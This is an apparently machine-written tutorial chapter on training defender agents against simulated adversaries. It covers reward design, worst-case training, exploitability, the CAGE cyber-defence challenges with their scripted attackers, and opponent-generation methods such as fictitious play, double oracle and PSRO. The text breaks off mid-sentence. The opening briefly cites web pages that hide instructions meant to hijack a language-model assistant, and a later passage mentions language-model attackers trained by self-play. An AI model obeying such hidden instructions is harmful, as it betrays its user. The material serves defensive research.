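# Generated Adversaries for Training Robust Agents

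## Training a defender against simulated opponents

A *defender* is a program that must do its job while an *adversary* tries to make it fail. For example, a program that guards a company network must keep the mail server running while an intruder moves from machine to machine, and a language-model assistant must summarise a web page even when the page hides instructions meant to hijack it. Developers usually have a defender practise against simulated opponents thousands or millions of times before it faces a real one. Programmers can write these opponents by hand or use a computer to generate them. The *opponent population* is the set of opponents the defender meets in training, together with how often each one appears. Real adversaries may not resemble any of these opponents, and most of the difficulty of the subject comes from this mismatch.

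### Policies, episodes and rewards

A *policy* is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to its next action. The rule can be probabilistic: *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) defines a policy as a probability for each available action. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights.

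A *simulator* is a program that models the environment where the defender will work. At each step, it takes the actions of the defender and its opponent, updates the environment's state, and returns what the defender would be able to observe. It also returns a *reward*, a number that rates how well the defender is doing. One run from start to finish is an *episode*.

*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) uses a simulator called Yawning Titan, which reduces a computer network to a set of linked nodes. At each step, the defender observes how the nodes connect, how vulnerable each one is and which ones the attacker controls. In the simplest version, it can then either scan the network or restore a node. The attacker starts from a fixed node, attacks on 90% of steps and idles on the rest, and its attacks always succeed. An episode lasts 100 steps. Under one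 of the study's reward schemes, the defender gets +1 for every step on which the attacker controls no nodes, −1 for every step on which it controls all of them, and zero otherwise.

What the defender tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of rewards over the episode:

$$R = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count a little less. Learning from such rewards is called *reinforcement learning*. The policy plays some episodes, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions that turn out better than expected become more likely, and the cycle repeats. Bates and colleagues ran 2.5 million steps, or 25,000 episodes, for a network of 50 nodes.

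The reward also determines what counts as a good defence. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) uses a network of 37 machines, each rated from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. A web server is rated 1, 4 and 2. The defender loses 5 points for each step in which an intruder has access to the server's data, 2 for switching the server off, and 1 for cutting it off from the rest of the network. Without the last two penalties, the best policy would be to shut down the whole network at the first step.

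### Why the opponents are simulated

A defender that learns by trial and error must lose many times before it succeeds. Losing on a live network would put working systems at risk, and a real intruder's attack can't be repeated 25,000 times for training. Bates and colleagues give essentially this reason for training in simulators, which allow enough interactions without that risk.

Even a safe replica can be too slow for training. The 37 machines are virtual and run inside a cyber range, a closed installation for security exercises, where an automated tool called Lore plays the intruder. An episode lasts two hours, and the defender's software checks for new events every 30 seconds, so two million steps would take about 694 days. Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (*The MAL Simulator*, 2026) therefore built a simulated version of the same network. Training two defenders side by side with two million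 steps took roughly two hours in the simulation.

Simulation is fast, but a policy that does well in a simulator may do worse in the environment it was meant for, a difference that Schott and colleagues discuss as the *reality gap*. The simulated opponent can contribute to this gap, since a simulator could reproduce every machine and cable correctly and still include an attacker that behaves unlike real ones.

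### Average score and worst score

A defender's measured performance depends heavily on the attacker it faces. In the cyber range, Nyberg and colleagues ran the attacker, Lore, in two configurations. One took the fastest path to the payroll machine and ignored machines off the route. The other picked its targets more randomly and had more actions available. With no simulated office workers on the network, a defender that did nothing averaged −2,904 against the direct attacker, the best result of the four automated defenders, because few valuable machines were compromised and every countermeasure carried a penalty. Against the exploring attacker, doing nothing averaged −11,020, and one of the trained policies did better, averaging −7,779. Ranking the defenders therefore requires deciding which opponents to include and how much weight to give each.

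There are two standard ways to decide. Write $U(\pi,\mu)$ for the return that a defender with policy $\pi$ can expect against an opponent with policy $\mu$. Let $M$ be the set of opponents available in training and $\beta(\mu)$ the share of episodes in which opponent $\mu$ appears. The *average-case objective* is to find the policy with the best average score over that distribution:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{\mu \in M} \beta(\mu)\, U(\pi,\mu)$$

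The *worst-case objective* is to find the policy whose score against its most damaging opponent is as high as possible:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\mu \in M} U(\pi,\mu)$$

*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) states both for an agent that must work with unfamiliar teammates, and the same formulas apply to opponents. Most training uses the first, often without much discussion. For example, each training episode in the MAL Simulator randomly draws one of three attackers, a network layout and a point of entry.

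Villin and colleagues object that a policy trained on a fixed mixture of opponents is optimal only for that mixture. If an opponent that was rare in training turns out to be common, the defender has no guarantee about its score. A policy that solves the worst-case problem is guaranteed an expected score no lower than its worst-case score against any mixture of the opponents in $M$. The guarantee does not cover opponents outside $M$.

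Making $M$ enormous prepares the defender for the worst case but makes it perform worse everywhere else. Schott and colleagues point out that a policy which must cope equally with every conceivable disturbance can end up choosing its actions uniformly at random, since no action is good under all of them. Testing involves a similar trade-off. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) warns that an agent with a good average score may still fail catastrophically against some attackers, but that judging it by its single worst result can be overly conservative where less is at stake. One compromise is the *conditional value at risk*, the agent's average score against the few per cent of attackers it handles worst. This equals the overall average if all attackers are included, and the worst case if only one is.

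### Best response and exploitability

Both objectives look only at opponents in the training set. To judge a defender against everything an adversary might do, take the finished policy and hold it fixed. As Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, observe, whoever plays the other side then faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and ordinary reinforcement learning can attack it. The policy that does best against a given, fixed opponent or mixture of opponents is the *best response*. For an adversary facing defender $\pi$ it is

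$$b(\pi) = \arg\min_{\mu} U(\pi,\mu)$$

where $\mu$ now ranges over every policy open to the adversary, in or out of $M$. The idea works in the other direction as well. A defender that solves the average-case objective exactly is, by definition, a best response to its opponent population.

The formula treats the contest as a *zero-sum game*, in which one player's payoff is the negative of the other's (*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, 2026). Real intruders want money or secrets, and the defender's losses are a by-product. The zero-sum assumption is cautious, since an adversary with other aims can do no more damage than one that aims only to do damage.

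*Exploitability* is how much worse a defender does against its best-responding adversary than the best possible defender would do against its own:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v^{*} - U(\pi, b(\pi)), \qquad v^{*} = \max_{\pi'} \min_{\mu} U(\pi',\mu)$$

The number $v^{*}$ is the *value* of the game, the score a perfect defender can guarantee against any adversary. If a policy's exploitability is zero, no other policy has a better worst case. Timbers and colleagues average this shortfall over both players, but the defender's shortfall is enough when only the defender matters.

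An agent can be far more exploitable than an ordinary match suggests. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent for 100,000 episodes in Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker, and played it against a much stronger program. The agent lost 0.72 points a game, which suggests a mediocre player. A perfect best response would have won about 2.39 points a game from it, averaged over the two seats, slightly more than it would win from a player who acts at random.

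Exploitability does not reflect how hard a flaw is to find. A strong chess program with one obscure losing line is as exploitable as a program that resigns every game. Exploitability also cannot be computed exactly for large problems. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has around $10^{160}$ decision points, far too many for the full search that an exact best response needs. In practice, researchers train an adversary against the fixed defender and measure how much the defender loses. This gives a lower bound on exploitability, since a better adversary might make the defender lose more.

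### A guard with three entrances

All of these quantities can be worked out by hand in a small example. A guard has one unit of effort to divide among three entrances, A, B and C. An attacker picks one entrance, and the attack succeeds with probability one minus the effort there. The guard's policy is simply the split, an episode is one attack, and the loss is the probability that the attack succeeds. (Score is loss with a minus sign.)

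Suppose the guard trains only on attacks at A and B and minimizes its worst-case loss. Effort at C would be wasted because no training attack happens there, and favouring either A or B makes the other an easier target, so the best choice is (1/2, 1/2, 0). The training loss is then 1/2 at either entrance, but an attack at C always succeeds.

Now suppose the guard trains on attacks at all three entrances. However it splits its effort, at least one entrance gets no more than 1/3, so an attack there succeeds with probability at least 2/3. An even split limits the loss to exactly 2/3. An attacker who picks an entrance at random guarantees the same expected loss, because every split of the full unit of effort loses 2/3 on average. The value of the game is therefore a loss of 2/3, and a guard's exploitability is how much more than 2/3 it loses to the best attack against it.

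| Entrances in training | Guard's split | Loss in training | Loss to a best-responding attacker | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| A, B, C | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

Training against the incomplete population gives a better score but a worse defence. Adding an opponent to $M$ can only lower the minimum in the worst-case objective or leave it unchanged, so a fuller population never improves the training score. With only one entrance in training, for example, the guard loses nothing. Worst-case training scores from different populations are therefore not comparable, and a disappointing score may be a sign of a more thorough test.

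Training the guard to minimize average loss does not help and can make things worse. If 60% of the training attacks come at A and 40% at B, the best average policy puts everything on A. The training loss drops to 0.4, but B and C are both left unguarded. Even training on attacks spread equally across all three entrances would not solve the problem, because every way of dividing the guard's full effort among them has the same average loss of 2/3, so the objective does not favor the even split.

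A similar but less clear-cut result came from the MAL Simulator. Nyberg and colleagues trained defenders against three attackers that search the network at random, breadth-first or depth-first. When the defenders then faced an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, their returns fell significantly. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that the new attacker preferred routes through software vulnerabilities, which take less time and set off fewer observable steps, whereas the search attackers used the available routes about equally. This differs slightly from the entrance C case, because the training attackers did use these routes, though none favoured them. An untrained, hand-written defender also did worse against the new attacker, so part of the drop must reflect a stronger attacker rather than a gap in the training population.

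### Where simulated opponents come from

So far the set $M$ has simply been given. Somebody has to fill it, and there are four main sources.

People can write the opponents as scripts, like the Yawning Titan attacker with its fixed 90% rule. *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) describes how network defence environments usually have such rules built in as fixed logic. A fixed collection of these rules is a *behaviour library*.

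Search in a simulator can find opponents that nobody designed by hand. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes one such method, which repeatedly trains an approximate best response to a mixture of the policies found so far and adds it to the population.

A model trained on recorded behaviour can produce new players that behave like the recorded ones. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) train such a model on games between simulated cooks in a shared kitchen, then search it for partners with whom their agent cooperates badly.

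Language models can write an attack program or act as the attacker themselves. In Trident, one language model plans an attack on a network and a second turns the plan into a Python program, which runs against the defender. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes *self-play* between language models, in which an attacker keeps learning against defenders that are learning to resist it.

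## Hand-written libraries of hostile behaviour

The simplest way to fill the set $M$ is to have people who understand attacks write the opponents by hand. The best-documented case comes from network defence. TTCP, a defence research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, runs public competitions called the CAGE Challenges, in which entrants submit defenders for a simulated network and the organisers supply the attackers. According to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, the first challenge came out in August 2021 and the second in April 2022. The second, CAGE Challenge 2, became a standard test for the field, so more network defenders have probably been trained against its two scripted attackers than against any others.

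### From a threat to a script

The work starts with choosing a threat. In Challenge 2, the threat is an intruder who wants to reach the server that keeps a factory running. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes a network of 13 machines in three sections, or subnets. The first holds ordinary user machines, the second holds the company's servers and the defender's own machine, and the third holds the operational machines, including the target server. The intruder starts every episode with full control ("root access") of one user machine, and the defender can never remove it from there.

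Next, the writers break the attack into steps. The intruder must find the machines on a subnet, identify the services running on one of them, exploit a weakness in a service to get in, escalate from ordinary access to root access, and disrupt the target. Each step becomes an action with its own rules in *CybORG*, a simulator that Standen, Lucas and colleagues (2021) built for experiments of this kind. Escalation, for example, always succeeds unless the defender has already removed the intruder. A defender that acts between the exploit and the escalation can therefore clean the machine and avoid the penalty for restoring it from scratch. A defender that acts later has to restore it.

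Experts can take such steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It lists techniques that analysts have seen in real intrusions and links many of them to the groups that used them. The CAGE actions closely match entries such as Remote System Discovery, Network Service Discovery and Exploitation of Remote Services. A writer who wants to imitate a particular intruder can combine the techniques listed for that group into a sequence, but still has to decide how the attacker picks its targets, how fast it moves and what it does when a step fails.

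The two attackers in Challenge 2 use the same steps but choose their targets differently. *B-line* has the network layout built in and takes the shortest route to the operational server. According to a developer guide on Ecosyste.ms, part of that route runs from user machine 3 or 4 to Enterprise host 0, then to Enterprise host 2, then to the operational server. *Meander* starts without the layout and tries to gain root access on every machine in one subnet before it moves on to the next. A third script, *Sleep*, does nothing, which tests whether a defender can tell that no attack is under way.

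Finally, a developer can vary a script by changing its parameters. In Yawning Titan, the simulator with the 90% attacker, changing a few numbers can make Dstl's *FixedRedAgent* a beginner or an expert. The agent has a skill level and a stock of "zero-days", attacks that always work. It uses up its zero-days first, then attacks random nodes with a success rate that depends on its skill, and it can develop new zero-days as it goes.

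The defender's reward in Challenge 2 at each step is

$$r = -0.1\,(h-1) - s - x - 10\,d$$

where $h$ and $s$ are the numbers of ordinary hosts and servers on which the attacker has root access, $x$ is 1 if the defender restored a machine, and $d$ is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. (The −1 in brackets excuses the machine that the defender can't clean.) A perfect score is zero. A total of −15 over 100 steps costs the defender as much as one and a half steps of disruption, so it is a good result.

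### An attacker made of tables

B-line and Meander have fixed behaviour, but for Challenge 4 the organisers wrote an attacker that other people could easily modify. CAGE Challenge's *Red Overview* describes it as a *finite-state machine*, a program that moves between a fixed list of states according to fixed rules. The attacker keeps a separate state for every machine it has found. The four basic states are knowing only the machine's address, also knowing its services, having user access, and having root access. Each has a second version for machines whose subnet the attacker has already scanned, and a ninth state marks machines where the attacker has nothing left to do.

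At each step the program updates the state of the machine it last acted on, using one table for successes and another for failures. It adds any machines it has just discovered and downgrades any from which the defender has expelled it. Then it picks a machine, by default at random, and draws an action from a table of probabilities. These are the default values that CAGE Challenge gives for machines in a subnet the attacker has not yet scanned:

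| What the attacker has | Scan subnet | Scan services, fast or quiet | Check for decoys | Exploit | Escalate | Disrupt or degrade services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address | 0.5 | 0.25 each | – | – | – | – |
| List of services | 0.25 | – | 0.25 | 0.5 | – | – |
| User access | 0.5 | – | – | – | 0.5 | – |
| Root access | 0.5 | – | – | – | – | 0.25 each |

Once the attacker has scanned the subnet, the scan's share goes to the other actions.

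We can work out much of the attacker's behaviour by hand from these numbers. If the attacker keeps working on one machine and every action succeeds, it takes an average of 38/9, or about 4.2, actions to get from a bare address to root access. The quickest route takes three actions (scan services, exploit, escalate), and the attacker follows it one time in eight, since each choice has probability 1/2. A defender that needs five steps to react will usually be too late.

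To make a new attacker, a developer edits the probabilities in the table, making sure that each row adds up to 1. The developer can also have the program choose servers 75% of the time, or favour machines in a particular state. One ready-made variant specialises in spreading through the network. A single script can therefore produce many different attackers, though they all share the same nine actions. They respond when they find a decoy or lose access to a machine, but they don't change their probabilities when a defender gets good at stopping them.

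Scripted pilots in air-combat simulators are built the same way, but their rules depend on geometry instead of machine states. A simple script might fire when the other aircraft is ahead and in range, turn towards it when it is ahead but too far away, and turn as tightly as possible when it is behind. An overriding rule makes the script climb whenever it gets too low. The parameters are the firing range, the tightest turn and the minimum height. A learning opponent could discover that minimum height and win by repeatedly drawing the script down to it, because the script will break off to climb every time, whereas a human pilot in its place would catch on after a fight or two.

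### What a readable opponent is good for

People can check a script in ways that they can't check a neural network. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) documents how the attackers in the Challenge 2 simulator behave and identifies a number of bugs in the simulator. Some kinds of successful exploit did not reliably trigger the defender's penalty, and some break-ins never appeared in the defender's observations. A defender trained in the simulator could score well partly because of these bugs.

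As part of the repair, Emerson and colleagues wrote a much faster copy of the simulator and used the scripts to check that it behaved like the original. They ran three simple defenders against B-line and Meander in both versions, for 500 episodes per pairing, and the average scores matched almost perfectly. The comparison works because B-line follows the same rules in both versions. If the attackers had kept learning, a difference in scores could have come from them rather than from the simulator.

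A developer can also replay a single failed episode move by move by fixing the seeds and keeping the same defender, because the finite-state attacker takes its random-number generator as an input. The Challenge 4 package includes an attacker that carries out a list of actions the developer types in, and another that prints the information it has gathered about each machine as it goes.

Researchers can also study a defender by watching how it performs against the scripts. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, analysed two defenders submitted to Challenge 2. They simplified the simulator's states and actions and tracked important events, which gave them some insight into why the defenders succeeded or failed.

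Reading a script can also expose its weaknesses. The list of exploits that Emerson and colleagues compiled shows that the scripts rank the exploits they can try on each machine, and put an attack on file-transfer services first wherever it is available. Defenders can set up a decoy called Femitter, which imitates a service vulnerable to that attack. Kiely and colleagues found that one of the best defenders in the competition relied heavily on Femitter decoys against B-line. That defender may simply have learned the script's order of preference, which a real intruder might not share.

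### Defenders that meet the other attacker

One way to test a library is to train a defender on one script and run it against another. This went badly in the first CAGE challenge, which used earlier versions of B-line and Meander. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Highnam and colleagues, 2022) describes the winning entry, which began as two specialists, one for each attacker. The B-line specialist lost 10.80 points against B-line and 61.05 against Meander. The Meander specialist lost 7.06 against Meander and 38.52 against B-line.

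They kept both specialists and trained a controller to choose between them at every step. This *hierarchical* defender lost 11.01 against B-line and 5.84 against Meander. A version given the attacker's identity did about equally well, so better identification would have helped the controller little. A version that chose between the specialists at random lost 41.68 and 33.52. Hierarchical designs also did best overall in Challenge 2, where Kiely and colleagues concluded that a single policy trained on one attacker does poorly against others.

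A more recent experiment makes the problem look smaller. Ramamurthy and Dhir (2025), in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*, designed a defender that represents the network as a graph to cope with changes in layout. A version trained only on Meander scored −15.93 against B-line, and one trained only on B-line scored −20.76 against Meander. They did not report how either version scored against the attacker it was trained on. The nearest such scores in the paper are for a different design, by the Cardiff University team that won Challenge 2, which trained one specialist for each attacker.

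| Defender | Trained on | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foley and colleagues, specialist | B-line | −10.80 | −61.05 |
| Foley and colleagues, specialist | Meander | −38.52 | −7.06 |
| Foley and colleagues, hierarchical | Both | −11.01 | −5.84 |
| Ramamurthy and Dhir, graph design | B-line | Not reported | −20.76 |
| Ramamurthy and Dhir, graph design | Meander | −15.93 | Not reported |
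| Cardiff specialists, as tested by Ramamurthy and Dhir | Same attacker as in the test | −13.23 | −16.28 |

(The first three rows come from Challenge 1 and the rest from Challenge 2, which gives the defender many more actions, so only scores within the same challenge are comparable.)

In the newer experiment, defenders seem to score about 3 points lower in one pairing and 4.5 in the other when they face an attacker they weren't trained on. Both differences are smaller than the ordinary variation between episodes. But the B-line-trained defender's scores against Meander had a standard deviation of 14.52, compared with 3.82 for the Cardiff specialist, so it must have had some episodes much worse than its average.

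The defender's design affects the results so much that I would not conclude from this that the choice of training attacker hardly matters. Another of Ramamurthy and Dhir's graph-based defenders trained against both attackers and still lost 41.78 against B-line, far more than the one that had never trained against B-line. When they shuffled the order of the machines in the defender's input but kept the same attackers as in training, the Cardiff specialists' losses rose to 699 and 521. A defender can therefore be fragile in ways that no library of attackers would fix.

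B-line and Meander are also similar, with the same actions and the same final target. A harder test is to change the attacker's behaviour partway through the attack. In *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2024) wrote an attacker that starts as Meander and switches to B-line at a random moment between steps 10 and 30, as an intruder might explore quietly before attacking the target. The Cardiff defender decides in the first three steps which attacker it faces and does not revise that decision. It averaged −32.03, roughly double the losses of the Cardiff specialists in Ramamurthy and Dhir's separate tests. A defender with a network trained to detect the switch averaged −19.56, and one that was notified of the switch directly by the simulator averaged −17.84.

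The Cardiff defender had trained on both halves of this attack, but not on the combination. It assumed that an attacker never changes its plan. That assumption had been harmless in the competition, but the combined attack violated it. Someone had to think of the assumption before they could write a script to test it.

### What practitioners recommended in 2026

In November 2025, 25 specialists from universities, companies and governments met online to discuss how to build better training environments for network defenders. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), published the following April, reports their conclusions. The participants still saw a use for fixed attackers early in a project. If the attacker never changes, a developer can rule out a change in its behaviour as the cause when the defender's score collapses.

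They advised against relying only on fixed attackers, which they thought would probably produce defenders that fail in real networks, particularly if the attackers are simplistic, predictable or easy to notice. They recommended attackers that act partly at random, switch strategies and adapt to what they find, and recommended having attacker and defender learn together where possible. They also suggested considering attackers based on language models, which might supply varied, goal-directed behaviour without anyone having to model it explicitly.

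This is informed opinion that Hicks and colleagues collected from a shared whiteboard and discussion. They did not run an experiment comparing fixed attackers with generated ones. Their case against fixed attackers rests partly on earlier findings that learned policies break under modest changes in their environment, and the shuffled machines are a striking example. They make the case for language-model attackers more tentatively, as a possibility.

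Scripts are still in everyday use. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, used the attackers that come with the simulator to study how a defender should weigh confidentiality against keeping services running. The standard attackers did not target the servers that mattered for this question, so the team wrote another attacker that switches at random between the usual targets and those servers.

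### Five criteria for a comparison

*Labour* is the expert time needed to build an opponent population and keep it useful. With a library, each new question tends to need a new script, as it did for Mujtaba and colleagues. A generator may produce its thousandth opponent with almost no extra work, but someone has to build the simulator or collect the data it learns from, and discard the opponents that make no sense. A fair comparison counts both those hours and the computing bill.

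*Coverage* is how much of a real adversary's possible behaviour appears in the population. The number of opponents is a poor measure of coverage, because a hundred finite-state attackers with slightly different tables may add less coverage than the single attacker that switches from Meander to B-line. A better measure is how much a trained defender loses to a *held-out adversary*, one used only for testing. Trident's language-model attacks on defenders trained on scripts are one such test.

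*Adaptation to the defender* is whether the opponent changes when the defender does. B-line takes the same route however often a defender blocks it, and a fixed set of attack prompts for testing a chatbot has the same limitation. One way to measure what the scripts miss is to compare the defender's loss against them with its loss against an approximate best response.

*Realism* is whether a real adversary could, and plausibly would, do what the simulated one does. Scripts have an advantage here because a writer can trace each step to a recorded intrusion. Generated attackers may find tricks that work only in the simulator, such as an exploit that does not appear in the defender's observations. But a script made of realistic steps can still produce an unrealistic intruder, such as one that ranks its exploits in the same order every time.

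*Auditability* is whether a person can find out what an opponent will do, and why, before running it against a defender. Being repeatable doesn't make an opponent auditable. A developer can replay a trained neural network from a fixed seed as exactly as a script, but can't read from its weights how likely it is to check for decoys. Anyone can look up that probability in the finite-state attacker's table.

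## Finding opponents by repeated best response in a simulator

Unlike B-line, an adversary that learns would look for another way in when a defender blocks its route. A developer can train such an attacker against the fixed defender, as when estimating exploitability, and then use it as a training opponent. The developer chooses the available actions and the reward but doesn't script the attacker's behaviour.

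Once the defender learns to stop the new adversary, the developer has to train another one, then improve the defender again, and so on. The main design choice is which earlier opponents each new policy should train against.

### Self-play

In plain self-play, each side trains only against the other side's latest policy. In a symmetric game like chess, one program can play both sides. Self-play needs no library of opponents, and the opponent gets stronger as the learner improves.

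Repeated best response can also cycle. Suppose the guard with three entrances and its attacker take turns, each switching to an exact best response to the other's latest policy. The attacker starts at A, so the guard puts all its effort on A. The attacker moves to B, the guard follows, and the attacker moves on to C or back to A. The guard always stops the attack it has just trained against, but the next attack always succeeds. After a thousand rounds, the guard still puts all its effort on one entrance, and its exploitability is still 1/3, the same as after the first round.

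Co-evolution researchers, who evolve competing populations of programs in parallel, had the same problem. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how those populations cycled and lost traits that seemed useless but later became useful again. Guarding A is such a trait. To address this, the researchers kept an archive of old strategies.

Real training adjusts a network gradually, so the swings are rarely this clear-cut. But a strong record against ordinary opponents doesn't show that they are gone. The Go program KataGo learned through self-play and became stronger than any human, yet it lost to adversaries trained to beat it.

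### Fictitious play

In 1951, the mathematician George Brown proposed a way to use the archive, called *fictitious play*. Each new policy is a best response to the average of all the opponent's past policies, weighted equally.

This means the guard puts all its effort on whichever entrance has been attacked most. Suppose the guard breaks ties in favour of the latest attack, and the attacker breaks ties alphabetically. The attacker then tries A, B and C in turn and the guard follows, so after three rounds the guard's average split is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is optimal. A fourth round changes the average to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). An attack at B now succeeds with probability 3/4, so exploitability is 1/12. These fluctuations shrink as the history gets longer. After 101 rounds, exploitability is 2/303, or less than 0.01.

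Training improves only the average of the guard's policies. The latest policy still defends only one entrance, and an attacker who knew which one would always get in. To benefit, the guard has to pick one of its past policies at random for each episode. An attacker who can't see the choice then faces the same odds as against a guard split evenly between the entrances.

*DiffFP* (2025) adapts fictitious play to continuous actions such as steering. It represents each best response as a *diffusion policy*, a network that starts from random noise and refines it into an action over several steps. A standard policy for continuous actions usually varies randomly around a single action. This is a problem when a racing driver could overtake on the left or on the right, because the average of the two leads to a collision. A diffusion policy can represent both options. The test environments included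 simulated racing, which is closer to air combat than to network defence.

Fictitious play is slow because it weights all past opponents equally. The weak opponents from the first few rounds stay in the average permanently, so each new policy spends part of its training on them.

### Double oracle

*Double oracle*, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, also keeps every past policy but recalculates the weights each time. An *oracle* here is any procedure that returns a best response, and each player has one. The algorithm works on a *restricted game*, in which both players may use only the policies found so far. It repeats three steps:

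1. Find a *Nash equilibrium* of the restricted game, meaning a pair of mixtures such that neither player can gain by changing its own mixture alone.
2. Ask each oracle for a best response to the other player's mixture, searching over all possible policies.
3. Add the responses to the restricted game and start again, or stop if neither response does better than the current mixture.

In the guard example, we can let the guard use any split from the start, so only the attacker's set has to grow. That set begins with only A.

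| Attacks found so far | Guard's best split | Loss in restricted game | Best attack on that split | Loss to that attack | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | B (or C) | 1 | 1/3 |
| A, B | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | C | 1 | 1/3 |
| A, B, C | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 2/3 | None better | 2/3 | 0 |

Exploitability is again the loss to the best attack minus the game's value of 2/3.

The algorithm finds C without anyone having thought of it, and its stopping test doesn't require the value of the game in advance. The guard's loss in the full game can't be lower than its loss in the restricted game, because the full game only adds attacks. It needn't be higher than the guard's loss to the best attack, because the guard already has a split that limits its loss to that amount. The true value therefore lies between these two losses, and the range narrows from 0–1 to 1/2–1 and then to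 exactly 2/3.

Exploitability does not improve so steadily. Adding B left it at 1/3, and only adding C reduced it. Bighashdel and colleagues point out that in some games it rises until the final iteration. A developer who runs out of money halfway may therefore have a defender that is no safer than the first round's, even though it has trained on many more opponents.

### Policy-space response oracles

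On a computer network, nobody can list all the policies or compute an exact best response. *Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, is an approximate form of double oracle. It finds responses with reinforcement learning or some other search instead of exact oracles, and it uses simulated episodes to estimate how well each defender does against each adversary. The developer can also train against a mixture other than the Nash equilibrium. Equal weights give fictitious play, for example, and putting all the weight on the latest policy gives the self-play described above.

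In the notation used earlier, with $D$ for the set of defenders and $p$ for the weights on them, the procedure is:

```
D = starting defenders;  M = starting adversaries
run episodes to estimate U(π, μ) for every pair in D × M

repeat:
    p, β = equilibrium weights over D and M, from the table U
    π_new = defender trained against adversaries drawn from M with weights β
    μ_new = adversary trained against defenders drawn from D with weights p
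    if neither new policy beats the current mixture by a set margin: stop
    add π_new to D and μ_new to M
    run episodes to fill in the new row and column of U

return D with weights p, and M with weights β
```

The opponents stay frozen during each training run, and the simulator draws one at the start of every episode. At the end, $M$ and $\beta$ form a population of opponents that were not written by hand. The defender is also a mixture, as in fictitious play.

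Security researchers used versions of this method early on. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) used it to decide which security alerts analysts should investigate first, with linear programming to find the equilibrium and a neural network for each response. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (2019) applied it to a defender that keeps changing its system's configuration so that what the attacker has learned becomes outdated.

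### AlphaStar's league

The best-known relative of PSRO is AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II that Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2019. It trained in a *league* of three kinds of agent. *Main agents*, which were meant to become strong players, played against themselves and against frozen copies of all the agents in the league, playing more often against the opponents that were hardest to beat. *Main exploiters* trained only to beat the current main agents. *League exploiters* looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared. The developers regularly added frozen copies of all three kinds to the league, and occasionally reset the exploiters to their starting point so that they would look for new weaknesses.

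An exploiter was useful even if its strategy worked only against the current main agent, because the main agent then had to learn to counter it. Playing against a saved copy of the exploiter kept the main agent from forgetting how. Bighashdel and colleagues count AlphaStar, which played StarCraft, among the PSRO-inspired programs that convincingly beat human experts. However, AlphaStar's developers assigned the roles by judgement and did not compute an equilibrium at each step, so double oracle's guarantee does not apply to the league.

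### What the guarantee requires

Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium of the full game if each player has finitely many policies and the oracles return exact best responses. Every round except the last adds at least one new policy, so the algorithm must eventually stop. It stops when neither oracle can improve on the current mixtures, which are then an equilibrium by definition.

This doesn't mean the method is fast. In the worst case the restricted game grows until it contains every policy, and Bighashdel and colleagues cite a proof that, under certain tie-breaking rules, the number of rounds can be exponential in the size of the game. A simulated network with limited actions, observations and steps has finitely many deterministic policies, but far too many to go through, and an aircraft with continuous controls has infinitely many.

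Reinforcement learning returns the best policy it found, which may not be the best one available. In a finite game, PSRO still converges eventually if every search has some chance of finding an improvement whenever one exists, but it is hard to know when to stop. For example, the route to entrance C may involve a long series of steps with no reward along the way, and the attacker's learner may never reach the end. Against the split (1/2, 1/2, 0), the best attack it finds then succeeds half the time, which is no better than what the attacker already has. The loop stops and reports that no adversary can improve, even though C is unguarded.

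Such a result can be called a *resource-bounded Nash equilibrium*, meaning that a search with the given resources found no way to beat it. I think nearly every claim of low exploitability in network defence should be read this way.

### Several learners searching for the same weakness

Using several learners can make the search less likely to miss opponents that a single learner would fail to find. *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents* (Palmer, Swaby and colleagues, 2025) extends double oracle to allow *multiple response oracles*, so that different reinforcement-learning methods can contribute policies to the same game. The extended method can also be used to compare the growing number of published defenders, since each one faces opponents trained against the whole collection as well as the scripted opponents its designers had in mind.

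They describe the repeated training as computationally expensive, and try to shorten it with *potential-based reward shaping*. The developer picks a function $\phi$ that rates how promising a state is, and adds the change in that rating to the reward at each step:

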